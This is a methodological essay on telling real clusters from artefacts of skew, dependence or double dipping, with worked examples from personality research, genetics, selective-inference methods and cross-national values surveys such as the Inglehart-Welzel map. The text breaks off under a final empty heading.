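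In *Reply to Katahira et al.*, which responded to an earlier version of the commentary, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted that skew can produce false clusters this way but argued that it can't explain their data. They divided people into 32 regions according to whether each trait was above or below average, and compared the number of people in each region with the number expected if the traits had the same skewed distributions but were independent. The average type has no region of its own, but the regions of the other three types were among the five most overpopulated. Skew alone did not account for the excess, and they concluded that the dimensional view, in which people differ only by degree, couldn't either.

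The second conclusion doesn't follow, because traits that vary by degree can be correlated. If the neuroticism scale is reversed and all five traits correlate at 0.2 within one bell-shaped cloud, about 7.7% of people are above average on all five, compared with 3.1% if the traits are independent. Ones and Wiernik also explain the lumps in the data by correlations between traits. They say conscientious people tend to be agreeable, so some combinations are more common than others. A fairer null would keep both the skew and the dependence, as Hennig and Lin's does.

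Gerlach described the types more modestly in Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, comparing them to lumps in pancake batter and placing people along a continuum. His evidence supports such lumps but not the "distinct" types described in the paper's abstract, at least if distinct means separated by a gap.

### Neighbouring countries and sibling models

All the nulls so far draw units independently. Independence is reasonable for raters who have never met, but neighbouring countries share languages, religions and migrants, and language models from the same developer often share training data. Such units would resemble each other even if their values had spread gradually.

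Hennig and Lin's third example shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. They clustered 80 snail species by which of 34 Aegean islands each one inhabits. A mixture model with BIC found eight clusters, and a comparison with a single normal distribution seemed to confirm them. But a species that lives on one island is more likely to live on neighbouring islands too. Hennig and Lin therefore built a second null model in which each species spreads mainly to neighbouring islands, and kept the numbers of islands per species and species per island realistic. Against this null, the p-value was 0.0697, and two groups fitted better than eight. They concluded that there was no evidence of clusters.

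The neighbours in that example are columns of the table, whereas neighbouring countries are rows, but an analyst can build a similar null for countries. Each value can vary smoothly over the map, with a correlation between countries such as

correlation = exp(−distance / L)

where the analyst estimates L from the data. If L is 3,000 km, countries 500 km apart correlate at 0.85 and countries 6,000 km apart at 0.14. Clustering such data will tend to produce compact regions that are easy to name after parts of the world. Groups that make sense on a map are therefore weak evidence of clusters, even though readers may find them convincing.

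For language models, the natural null model is a family tree. Suppose one model has two successors, each of these has two, and so on until the fourth generation has 16 models. Each new model copies its parent's values and adds a random change of the same typical size. Dividing the 16 models by which of the first two successors they descend from accounts for about 31% of the expected variance, whereas an arbitrary division of 16 independent models into halves would account for about 7%. The two families do differ, but no developer set out to create two schools of values and no step in the tree was unusual. A split is therefore evidence of more than inheritance only if it accounts for more variance than such a tree would produce.

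Relatedness also affects tests with random labels. Suppose 16 models come from four developers, two American and two Chinese, with four models each. There are 6,435 ways to divide 16 models in half, so shuffling the models can give a p-value as low as 0.00016. But if models from the same developer resemble each other, the analyst should shuffle whole developers. There are only three ways to divide four developers into pairs, so the p-value can't be lower than one third.

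### Clusters and clines in human genetics

Geneticists have argued about the same problem in data on human populations. A cline is a gradual geographic change in gene frequencies. *Complex genetic patterns in human arise from a simple range-expansion model* explains that we would expect clines if people mostly have children with others who live nearby. In 2002, however, Noah Rosenberg and colleagues sorted 1,056 people from 52 populations into six genetic clusters without using their places of origin. Five of the clusters matched major regions, such as Africa and East Asia.

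David Serre and Svante Pääbo replied in 2004 that these clusters were artefacts of the study design. If researchers sample people at distant points along a cline and skip the places between, the data contain gaps that the population doesn't have. Serre and Pääbo found weaker clusters when they used samples spread more evenly over the globe. They also objected to the clustering model, which assumed that gene frequencies in different populations are correlated.

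Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005), in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, replied that Serre and Pääbo had changed too many things at once. In addition to a more even sample, they had used a different model and fewer people, and some of their analyses had only 20 genetic markers. *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*, a case study of the dispute, also notes that Serre and Pääbo changed both the data and the model while keeping the same software.

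Rosenberg and colleagues therefore varied one factor at a time, in 367,220 runs on up to 1,048 people and 993 markers. They measured how strongly the software assigned each person to a single cluster. With the other factors fixed, sample size explained on average 51% of the variation in this measure, the number of markers 45%, and the geographic spread of the sample 4.5%. In 174 of 210 comparisons, less even samples gave weaker clusters, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo's argument implies. The assumption about correlated frequencies did matter, as Serre and Pääbo had said, but Rosenberg and colleagues defended it on the grounds that populations share ancestors.

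They also compared genetic and geographic distance between populations. Genetic distance grew gradually with geographic distance between populations on the same side of a barrier such as an ocean or the Himalayas, and most pairs on opposite sides showed a small extra jump. So the data contained both clines and clusters, and some people from places in between had mixed membership. Because the jumps were small, the software needed many markers to find the clusters.

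Researchers could run the same check on values. For each pair of countries, they would fit

difference in values = a + b · (geographic distance) + c · (1 if a proposed border separates the pair, otherwise 0)

A positive c means that values differ more across the border than distance explains. The 62 GLOBE societies form 1,891 pairs, but each society appears in 61 of them, so an ordinary significance test on the pairs would give p-values that are far too small. The border also has to come from a map, a language family or an earlier survey. If the researchers drew it by clustering the same values, c would usually be positive even if the data formed a pure gradient.

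### Whether any null is justified

All these nulls involve choices, and some researchers conclude that none of them is legitimate. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022) took this position in a letter defending subtypes of major psychiatric disorders that they and others had found in brain scans. Nils Winter and Tim Hahn had asked for a significance test and suggested SigClust's procedure. *Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes* argues that a null model would have to define "no structure", which has no universal definition because "cluster" has none. SigClust assumes that a cluster is one normal distribution, and Zhang and colleagues call this an unjustified hypothesis that would itself need testing. They propose checking the subtypes against other kinds of data instead, and report that the subtypes matched differences in cortical thickness, genetic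 risk scores and gene activity.

The objection is a good reason to distrust rejections. If a normal distribution doesn't describe the patients, rejecting it is weak evidence of subtypes. Hennig and Lin accept a version of this objection. Their test uses one set of estimated parameters. Another set might also fit the data and produce higher scores, so their p-values tend to be too small. They advise more confidence when the real data clearly differ from all the simulations, and suggest repeating the test with slightly different parameters.

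But the objection is much weaker when the test fails to reject a model without clusters. If such a model produces scores as high as the real ones, clusters aren't needed to explain those scores. This is true even if the model is somewhat arbitrary, because one adequate explanation without clusters is enough. Evidence for clusters would then have to come from a feature of the data that the model can't reproduce.

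Checking the clusters against other data doesn't show that they are real either, because the two halves of a gradient of severity would probably also differ in cortical thickness and gene activity.

The lack of a universal definition of a cluster is also less of an obstacle than the letter suggests, because researchers can state which kind of cluster they mean, as Hennig recommends. Gelman and Hennig ask for a "paper trail" from outside information to the assumptions of an analysis. The methadone null has such a trail because its assumptions draw on the fact that doctors renew prescriptions weekly. A null for a value survey could be based on the answer scale, the correlations between values and the distances between countries.

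Failing to reject the null can still mislead if the null is too flexible or the test too weak. No test would reject a null that copies the whole dataset. *Clusters that are not there* (2024) cites an estimate that small samples can be enough to detect clusters, but only with more than 30 independent measures on which the groups differ by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. Thirty such differences put the centres 3.7 standard deviations apart, whereas ten put them only 2.2 apart, which is barely enough to produce two peaks in the distribution. Before reading much into a negative result, analysts can simulate data with clusters at the distance they care about and count how often their test finds them.

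## Tests of group differences on the data that formed the groups

Instead of simulating data without clusters, which takes work, researchers often form groups from a table of scores, run a t-test or an analysis of variance on the same scores, and present the significant difference as proof that the groups exist. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, call this double dipping and report that it is still common among biologists, who cluster cells by gene activity and then test the same genes.

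Suppose 100 people have scores drawn from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst splits them at the mean. The lower group will average about −0.80 and the upper group about 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 within each. With 50 people per group,

t = (0.80 + 0.80) / (0.60 · √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

and the p-value is below 10⁻²², although everyone came from the same population.

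A t-test compares the observed difference with the differences expected by chance between groups fixed in advance. Here the analyst put the low scores in one group and the high scores in the other, so a large difference was certain. More data makes the mistake look more convincing, because t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 people, t would be about 42.

Neufeld and colleagues tested how accurate ordinary confidence intervals are after clustering. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 90% of the time did so in 37% of simulated datasets with no signal, 86% with a medium signal and 91% with a strong one. The ordinary method therefore works when the clusters are obvious but fails when there are none, which is the case a test for clusters has to detect.

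### Splitting the sample

Forming the groups in one half of the sample and testing them in the other doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. The people in the second half have no group labels, so the analyst has to use their scores to assign them to groups, and then tests those same scores. In the example, 100 new people sorted at the first sample's mean would again form groups averaging about −0.80 and 0.80, and t would again be about 13. Gao and colleagues found far too many false positives when they split 2,000 simulated datasets this way and used a three-nearest-neighbour classifier to assign the new points to groups.

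Splitting does work if the labels come from something independent of the scores under test. Data thinning, one of the methods that Neufeld and colleagues review, splits each score instead of the sample. If a score X has normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, the analyst draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/4, and computes

first part = X/2 + ζ  second part = X/2 − ζ

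Because the noise in the two parts is independent and everybody has both parts, the analyst can form groups from the first parts and run an ordinary t-test on the second. In the example, t would then vary around 0. But the added noise blurs the groups, and two analysts who draw different random numbers may get different groups.

### Conditioning on the groups

Selective inference uses all the data for both steps but changes what the analyst compares the difference with. The comparison covers only datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same groups. For hierarchical clustering, Gao and colleagues proceed as follows:

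1. Cluster the data, choose two groups, and measure the distance d between their means.
2. Hold everything else fixed: each unit's position relative to its group's mean, the centre of the two groups together, the direction of the line between their means, and all other units.
3. Slide the two groups along that line to other distances φ, and find the set S of distances at which the algorithm still returns both groups.
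4. Compute

   p = P(φ ≥ d, given that φ is in S)

Before the restriction to S, φ has the same distribution as it would if the groups had been fixed in advance. This is the distribution of σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times a chi variable with one degree of freedom per column of the table, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

The same steps work for the 100 people if k-means forms the two groups. The distance d is 1.60. Suppose the person nearest the border is 0.01 away from it. Pushing the groups together by more than 0.02 moves that person across the border and changes the groups, so S starts at 1.58. For groups fixed in advance, a distance of 1.60 or more would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a distance of 1.58 or more would be almost as improbable. The selective p-value is the ratio of the first probability to the second, about 0.45, which gives no reason to think that the groups differ.

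If the groups had the same means but nobody was within 0.5 of the border, S would start at 0.60 and the p-value would be below 10⁻¹².

K-means is harder in general because many different sequences of assignments can end in the same groups. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, therefore impose the stricter condition that every unit receive the same label at every step when the algorithm starts from the same centres. Each requirement is a quadratic inequality in φ, so a computer can solve for S exactly. In one illustration, the two means were 4.37 apart and S started at 3.59.

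The stricter condition keeps false positives at the chosen rate but makes real differences harder to detect, because it leaves less information for the test. Neufeld and colleagues also found the results "surprisingly sensitive" to the random seed that sets the starting centres.

### What the noise stands for

Both methods assume that each unit's scores are true values plus normal noise, that units are independent, and that the analyst knows the noise's covariance. For people drawn from one population, σ can be the spread of that population, as in the example. For countries, the sampling error of each country's average is a more natural choice, and it is much smaller.

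If the 100 scores were country averages with a σ of 0.1, the selective p-value would fall from 0.45 to below 10⁻³⁰. The test would be right to reject equal means, because the countries in the lower half do have lower averages than those in the upper half. But that would also be true if all 100 countries lay along a gradient. A valid selective test can therefore show that two groups of countries have different means without showing that there is a gap between them.

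### Unknown covariance

Analysts rarely know the covariance, and estimating it from the clustered data can make the test reject too often. In the example, the standard deviation within groups is 0.60 although the true σ is 1, because splitting a population leaves less spread in each part. Using 0.60 lowers the p-value from 0.45 to 0.11. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, simulated data with a single group. With the within-group estimate, Chen and Witten's test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%.

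Estimating the covariance from the whole sample makes the test miss more real differences, because the distance between real groups inflates the estimate. In simulations with two well-separated groups, the test detected 18% of the true differences with this estimate, compared with 78% with the true covariance.

Chen and Gao's own test does not need the estimate. It holds the combined covariance of the two groups fixed, generates many rearrangements of their scores by random rotations, and keeps only those in which the algorithm returns the same groups. The p-value is based on how many of these are at least as well separated as the real data. In the same simulations, this test rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses and detected 99% of the true differences.

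They also tried the new test on drug reviews, which a language model had turned into lists of numbers (embeddings). K-means split 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two groups. An ordinary test gave a p-value of 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the new test gave 0.14. K-means also split 300 reviews of drugs for depression, acne and birth control into groups that largely matched the three conditions. The new test found a difference between all three pairs of groups, with p-values of 0.005 or less. Chen and Witten's test, with the whole-sample covariance, found no difference between any of them.

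The new test still requires normally distributed data, and survey answers on a six-point scale are not normally distributed. Moderate violations did limited harm after k-means. When 5% of the scores piled up at the bottom of the scale, the false positive rate was at most 7.1%. After average linkage, data with heavy tails produced too many false positives. The two groups together must also contain at least two more units than the table has columns, or at least 11 societies for GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions.

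### Clusters in learned representations

Researchers often pass their data through a neural network and cluster its output, as with the drug reviews. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends selective inference to this case. Its test compares two clusters on one of the original columns, such as the activity of one gene. The method covers networks that act as a linear function within each of many small regions of their input. It moves along a line of altered datasets, finds where the network switches from one region to the next, and collects every stretch where the final clusters stay the same.

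In simulations without clusters, the ordinary test produced too many false positives at every sample size and number of columns, while the new test's false positive rate stayed at 5%. Using only the stretch around the real data was also valid but detected fewer real differences.

The network must be fixed in advance and trained on other data. If researchers train it on the data they cluster, the training also helps to create the groups, and the theory doesn't cover that. The covariance must be known here too. A study that clusters text embeddings from an existing language model could meet the first condition if the texts were not in the model's training data.

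### Nine clusters of countries by music

Kim and Park (2025), in *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?*, grouped countries by their popular music. They took the 100 most viewed long-running hits from the YouTube charts of each of 62 countries and used an audio model to describe each song with 512 numbers. A country's profile was the difference between the average of its songs and the global average. They used k-means to divide the countries into nine clusters, the number with the highest silhouette score.

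To validate the clusters, Kim and Park reduced the 512 numbers to two coordinates with t-SNE, which tends to exaggerate gaps, and ran a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) on the coordinates. It tests whether groups have the same means on several columns at once, using Wilks' lambda:

λ = det(W) / det(T)

The statistic λ is det(W)/det(T), where det is the determinant, W is a matrix describing the spread within groups, and T is a matrix describing the total spread of the units. A λ of 1 means that the groups have identical means, and a λ near 0 means that little of the spread is within groups. Kim and Park obtained a λ of 0.0064 (p < 0.001) and concluded that the clusters are "statistically distinct".

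The clusters and the coordinates both come from the same 512 numbers, so this test repeats the t = 13 mistake with more variables. We should expect a low λ whether or not the countries form clusters. If points fill a square evenly and an analyst cuts it into nine equal squares, each coordinate keeps a ninth of its variance within each square, and λ is (1/9)² = 0.012. With only 40 points, λ would be about 0.008. The reported value is only slightly lower than the value an arbitrary grid produces in data without clusters.

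None of the selective tests above can be used for this analysis. Chen and Gao's test would need at least 514 countries in two clusters, and the others need a known covariance. Kim and Park could instead have simulated countries without clusters, run the whole procedure on them, including k-means and t-SNE, and compared the resulting values of λ with 0.0064.

Their second check is much better, because it compares the nine clusters with eight cultural zones from the World Values Survey, which group countries by their answers about values and not by their music. The adjusted Rand index was 0.347, so the two groupings agree more than they would by chance. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.701. With this many groups, two unrelated groupings would have a much lower V, about 0.36 for 62 countries or 0.45 for the 40 countries listed in Kim and Park's table of clusters. The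 usual chi-squared p-value would not be accurate here, because the countries are spread too thinly over 72 combinations of cluster and zone.

The comparison therefore supports the claim that countries in the same cultural zone tend to have similar popular music, but it doesn't show that shared values are the reason. Spain is in a cluster with Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Chile and Peru, which suggests that language plays a role, since countries with a common language can share the same hits. The comparison also doesn't show that there are nine clusters, or any clusters at all, because two gradients that both follow geography would produce matching groups too.

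### Variables left out of the clustering

An ordinary test is valid if the variable under test played no part in forming the groups or in choosing the method or the number of groups. Neufeld and colleagues give an example from biology, using blood cells that other researchers had sorted into types with fluorescent markers, separately from measuring their gene activity. When k-means divided 1,999 cells of two types into two groups by gene activity, the groups matched the sorted types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. It is hard to think of an equally independent way to sort people by their values, so studies of values mostly have to rely on outcomes such as votes or choices between chatbot answers.

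Groups made by splitting a continuous range of scores can also differ significantly on an outcome left out of the clustering. Suppose the 100 people's scores correlate at 0.5 with such an outcome. The two halves will differ on it by about 0.8 standard deviations, with a t of about 4.4. This t-test is valid even though there are no clusters. The group label accounts for 16% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 25% for the original score.

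To find out whether the groups add anything, the analyst can fit

outcome = a + b · score + c · (1 if in the upper group, otherwise 0)

In this example, c is 0 on average. A value of c clearly different from 0 would be better evidence for the groups. But a curved relationship between score and outcome can also produce such a value, so the analyst should check whether a smooth curve fits the data equally well.

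The outcome should also come from a different source if possible. Groups that k-means formed from uncentred ratings may differ on left-out items from the same questionnaire only because their members use the rating scale differently. Voting records or observed choices avoid this problem.

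## Clusters of countries in values surveys

The best-known grouping of countries by values is the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places countries on two dimensions and draws borders around zones such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. Schwartz, the GLOBE researchers and others have reported similar groups using other questionnaires. These groupings combine several claims that need separate tests: that nations have distinct values, that nations with a shared heritage resemble each other, and that there is a definite number of zones with definite borders.

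### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Researchers build the map from ten indicators in the World Values Survey: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, national pride, whether children should learn obedience or independence, and "post-materialism", which means putting freedom and participation ahead of order and economic stability. They average each country's answers, then reduce the ten averages to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and quality of life. De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, rebuilt the map for 54 countries and found that two dimensions accounted for 71%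 of the variance in the ten averages.

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker drew the zones by hand rather than with a clustering algorithm, using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations as a guide. Religion and colonial history come from outside the survey, so testing whether the zones differ in their scores isn't double dipping, as it would be if k-means had formed them. But the test becomes circular if a country's place on the plot influences its zone, and people drawing boundaries by hand can adjust them to fit awkward cases.

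*Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) compared the share of variance between societies explained by the zones with the share explained by two economic factors, income per person and the structure of the workforce.

| Variance explained by | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Zones alone | 56% | 53% |
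| Both together | 76% | 79% |
| Added by zones | 43 points | 3 points |

On the traditional axis, the zones add far more than chance would. Randomly assigning eight zone labels to the 64 societies would add about 8 points beyond the economic factors. On the survival axis, random labels would add about 3 points, at least as much as the real zones add.

Wealth and heritage overlap, so Inglehart and Welzel note that heritage could account for anything from 3% to 53% of the variance on the survival axis, and they use the midpoint, 28%. The lower figure seems more relevant to a test of clusters, because a gradient of wealth can explain the rest without any cultural zones. Protestant Europe may be an exception, because it scores about half a standard deviation higher on both axes than other societies, even after allowing for wealth and communist rule.

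Zones can differ without having gaps between them. Nine equal squares cut from an evenly filled map, as in the music example, would account for 89% of the variance on each axis. The actual zones account for 56% and 53%, so countries with different heritages must often lie close together.

The positions of individual countries are much better established. The two dimensions appeared again when Inglehart and Baker added 23 countries, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the relative positions of countries and zones as "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s. Large samples also make country averages precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of a country's average is about 0.06 standard deviations of the country averages, even on a question where only a fifth of the variance lies between countries.

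Inglehart and Welzel also used earlier data to predict where 64 societies would lie on the map in 1999–2001. Their model used income, workforce composition, years of communist rule and cultural zone. On average, the predicted and observed positions fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. Twelve of the societies were new to the survey, which makes this a more serious test than most in the field. For the other 52, the zone's part of the prediction was based partly on their own earlier answers.

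A prediction this accurate can still put a country in the wrong zone. On a square map, a circle covering 2% of the area is 16% as wide as the map, while a square zone covering an eighth of the area is 35% as wide.

The positions also depend on describing each country by its average answers. De Benedictis and colleagues give the example of two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others. In one country the believers trust others, and in the other the non-believers do. The averages are identical, but belief and trust are linked in opposite ways. De Benedictis and colleagues therefore use a distance measure with one part for the answers and another for the links between answers. The part for answers correlates at 0.89 with distances on the original map, and the part for links correlates at −0.03. Grouping countries by these links would probably produce quite different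 zones.

### Schwartz, GLOBE, and Ronen and Shenkar

Schwartz's early comparison of countries used 38 samples of teachers and 35 of students from 38 nations. He averaged the value ratings in each sample, combined them into broad cultural orientations such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, and plotted the countries in two dimensions. He then marked regions on the plot, including Western Europe, the English-speaking countries and Latin America. Comparing teachers with teachers reduces the risk that countries differ only because their samples contain different occupations. The student samples also allow a replication test, because regions found among teachers should reappear among students. But as on the Inglehart-Welzel map, regions drawn on a plot will look coherent whether or not there are gaps between them.

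The GLOBE researchers proposed their groups before testing them, which leaves less room for adjusting them to fit the data. Gupta, Hanges and Dorfman (2002), in *Cultural clusters*, divided 61 nations into ten clusters. Four cover Europe (Nordic, Germanic, Latin and Eastern), and the others are Anglo, Latin American, Sub-Saharan African, Arab, South Asian and Confucian Asian. They used discriminant analysis, which takes the group labels as given and finds the weighted combinations of scores that best separate the groups. They fitted it to half of the data, tested it on the other half and reported "strong support" for the ten clusters.

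Good accuracy on held-out data would show that the labels carry information about values, since guessing among ten equal groups is right only 10% of the time. It wouldn't show that the groups are clusters. Suppose societies are spread evenly along a line, and we divide the line into ten equal segments. If the held-out measurements have a standard error of a tenth of a segment's length, assigning each society to the group with the nearest average is right about 93% of the time, even though no gaps separate the groups.

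If the data are split into halves with different respondents from the same societies, the test mainly checks sampling error, which is small in a large survey. If the halves contain different societies, the clusters have to be identified from only about three societies each.

Ronen and Shenkar (2013), in *Mapping world cultures*, took another approach and combined earlier groupings of countries by work-related attitudes. They required at least 15 countries per study, rejected student samples and left out studies that had fixed their clusters in advance. To measure a cluster's cohesion, they took every pair of its countries and computed

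proportion apart = studies that separate the pair / studies that include both

They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to pairs that more studies covered. A cluster whose members always appear together scores 0. The Arab and Anglo clusters were the most cohesive, and the Confucian and Far Eastern clusters the least. Latin America didn't form a single cohesive cluster, despite the religion and language that the Spanish brought there.

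This is the best check of robustness among the four groupings, because the earlier studies used different questionnaires and samples. If the same countries group together in every study, the reason is unlikely to be one analyst's choice of distance measure or linkage method. But studies would also tend to agree if they were dividing the same continuous gradient into groups, and the Arab countries could always appear together simply because they are close to each other on that gradient.

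### Whether regions regroup by nation

All four groupings mostly treat nations as units, which assumes that a nation has a reasonably coherent set of values. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) tested this assumption in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* They clustered 299 regions from 28 countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. Each country's regions would cluster together if national culture mattered a lot, and would mix with other countries' regions if it mattered little.

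*National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) reports that 58 of 64 regions in seven Sub-Saharan African countries (91%) clustered with the other regions of their country. We might expect the nation to matter least in Sub-Saharan Africa, because colonial borders there ignored existing cultures. Chance can't explain the clustering, since in a tree built by random mergers, ten particular regions out of 64, such as the ten in Ghana, would have far less than one chance in a billion of forming their own branch.

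Two of Minkov and Hofstede's choices probably raised the 91% result, though neither seems likely to account for a figure that high. They arrived at their 26 questions by trial and error, which would make national clusters more likely if the search favoured questions on which nations differ. When regions from several countries shared a cluster, they also looked through the dendrogram for smaller branches that matched nations.

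Van Pinxteren's main objection is that regional averages can hide differences between ethnic groups. If a country has two ethnic groups with very different values, and both live in equal numbers in its two regions, the regions will have the same averages and the test will find a coherent nation. He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, using the 2014–2015 round of the Afrobarometer, a survey of political attitudes in African countries. He kept the clustering method (average linkage with correlation distance) and weighted each group's answers by age and sex to make the groups comparable.

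The table shows the five countries that appear in both studies, with the number of units in each country's largest cluster.

| Country | Regions (Minkov and Hofstede) | Ethnolinguistic groups (van Pinxteren) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 41 of 47 (87%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

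Across 26 Sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered by nation. The lowest possible percentage is 14%, because the count includes at least one group from every country, even Zambia, whose four groups were all in different clusters. The results varied widely between countries. All 12 groups in Liberia clustered together, as did all nine in Botswana, whereas Uganda's 14 groups were in nine different clusters.

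Van Pinxteren changed both the units and the survey, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 87% to 63% to the units. His 32 questions include ratings of the president's performance and the country's economy. People in the same country are judging the same president and economy, which should favour national clusters, except where ethnic groups disagree about the president. So the 67% may be too high for some countries and too low for others.

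South Africa shows how much the result can depend on the data. According to eCampusOntario's *The GLOBE Framework*, GLOBE puts white South Africans in the Anglo cluster with Britain and the United States, and black South Africans in the Sub-Saharan cluster with Nigeria and Zambia. In van Pinxteren's analysis, English-speaking and Afrikaans-speaking white South Africans share a subcluster with six black South African groups, including the Xhosa and the Sotho. His data include no Britons or Americans to group white South Africans with, and the questions are about politics, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But they support different answers to whether South Africa is one cultural unit.

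Studies outside Africa mostly support using the nation as the unit of analysis. Inglehart and Baker found that the values of different religious groups within a society differ much less than those of different societies. *On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) plotted groups from five large countries and found that they formed distinct national clusters. It also reports that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain almost no variance beyond what nations explain. These findings are compatible with van Pinxteren's results, since a pattern can hold on average across the world but not in Uganda.

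Regions within a country can also be coherent units. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used survey data from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. The regions differed along a dimension from individualism to collectivism that resembled the one between nations and was also related to wealth.

### How much of the variance lies between countries

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman's meta-analysis of 558 studies, found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Critics of the idea of national culture often cite this figure, which seems to contradict the regional results.

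The share depends on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 questions. For each question they computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between countries:

s = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

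These shares imply how often individuals differ in the opposite direction from their countries' averages. If two countries are a typical distance apart and answers follow bell curves, a random person from the lower-scoring country scores higher than a random person from the other with probability Φ(−√(s / (1 − s))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Topic | Share between countries | Chance that the person from the lower-scoring country scores higher |
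|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 25% |
| Religion | 26% | 28% |
| Migration | 17% | 33% |
| Economy | 13% | 35% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 38% |

If countries did not differ at all, this chance would be 50%. People from different countries therefore overlap a great deal, even on sexuality. Three of the map's ten indicators, those on homosexuality, abortion and God, belong to the two topics with the largest differences. Questions about what children should learn had an average share below 10%.

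Akaliyski and colleagues object that culture is collective, so researchers should compare group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. They found that nations account for most of the variance in values once people's answers are averaged by town or region. This is compatible with the critics' figure of 80% of variance within countries. Suppose 20% of the variance lies between countries, 4% between regions of the same country, and 76% between people in the same region. Averaging 100 people per region reduces the 76% to 0.76%. Countries then account for 20 / (20 + 4 + 0.76) = 81% of the variance between regional averages.

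The same answers can put 80% of the variance within countries or 81% between them. Small differences on 26 questions also add up, which helps regions group by nation even though their inhabitants' answers overlap heavily. The regional test supports claims about national averages but doesn't justify predicting a person's values from their nationality.

Inglehart and Welzel made a stronger claim in 2010, that differences between nations dwarf those within them. They drew an ellipse on the map showing the average standard deviation within countries, and it covered only a tiny part of the map. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's individual answers. If 20% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation within a country is twice that of the country averages. For it to be half that of the country averages, 80% of the variance would have to lie between countries, and no topic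 that Palikot and colleagues studied had a share near that.

Combining several questions raises the share of variance that lies between countries, but probably not enough to exceed the variance within them. For example, if ten questions each have a share of 20%, and answers correlate at 0.5 between countries and 0.1 within them, the share for the total score is 42%. Part of the map's visual effect comes from scaling its axes to the country averages, which makes countries fill the plot whether their people differ a lot or only slightly.

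### Whether questions mean the same everywhere

These comparisons also assume that a question means the same thing in every country, which psychologists call measurement invariance. They usually test it with a model of the form

answer = τ + λ · value + noise

Here "value" is the person's true position, λ is how strongly the question reflects it, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose value is 0. If λ is the same in every country, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether older people are more traditional in each one. To compare country averages, they also need τ to be the same.

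Suppose a translation makes a statement milder, so everybody in one country answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.40 and a fifth of the variance lies between countries, the country averages have a standard deviation of 0.63. The translation alone moves the country's average on that question by 0.8 of that standard deviation, which could be enough to change which countries it appears closest to.

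Resampling respondents wouldn't reveal this error. The error would also make the country look more coherent in Minkov and Hofstede's test, because it moves all of the country's regions in the same direction. Translation could also explain part of van Pinxteren's lower figure, since ethnolinguistic groups may answer in different languages.

A shared language could even produce whole zones. The two most cohesive clusters in Ronen and Shenkar's synthesis, Arab and Anglo, each have a common language. Most Latin American countries also share a language, but their cluster was not cohesive, so language can't be the whole explanation.

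In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the map's two dimensions are comparable across countries and concluded that they are only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that researchers should judge a measure of national culture by how well it predicts other features of nations, such as democracy. They argued that individuals' answers need not correlate in the same way in every country.

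The reply is a reasonable defence of the broad gradient, because scores dominated by translation errors would probably not predict much. It is a weaker defence of the zones, which depend on the positions of particular countries. Even if a score correlated at 0.8 with democracy, countries would typically lie 0.6 standard deviations from the score that their level of democracy predicts, so individual positions could still contain sizeable errors. De Benedictis and colleagues' results also give the critics some support, because if the links between answers differ from country to country, λ probably does too.

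Missing answers can also distort averages. In the data that De Benedictis and colleagues used, more than 30% of respondents gave no usable answer about petitions in Algeria, homosexuality in Yemen and post-materialism in New Zealand. If people with unpopular opinions stay silent, the country's average will be too close to the majority view.

### Borders and the number of zones

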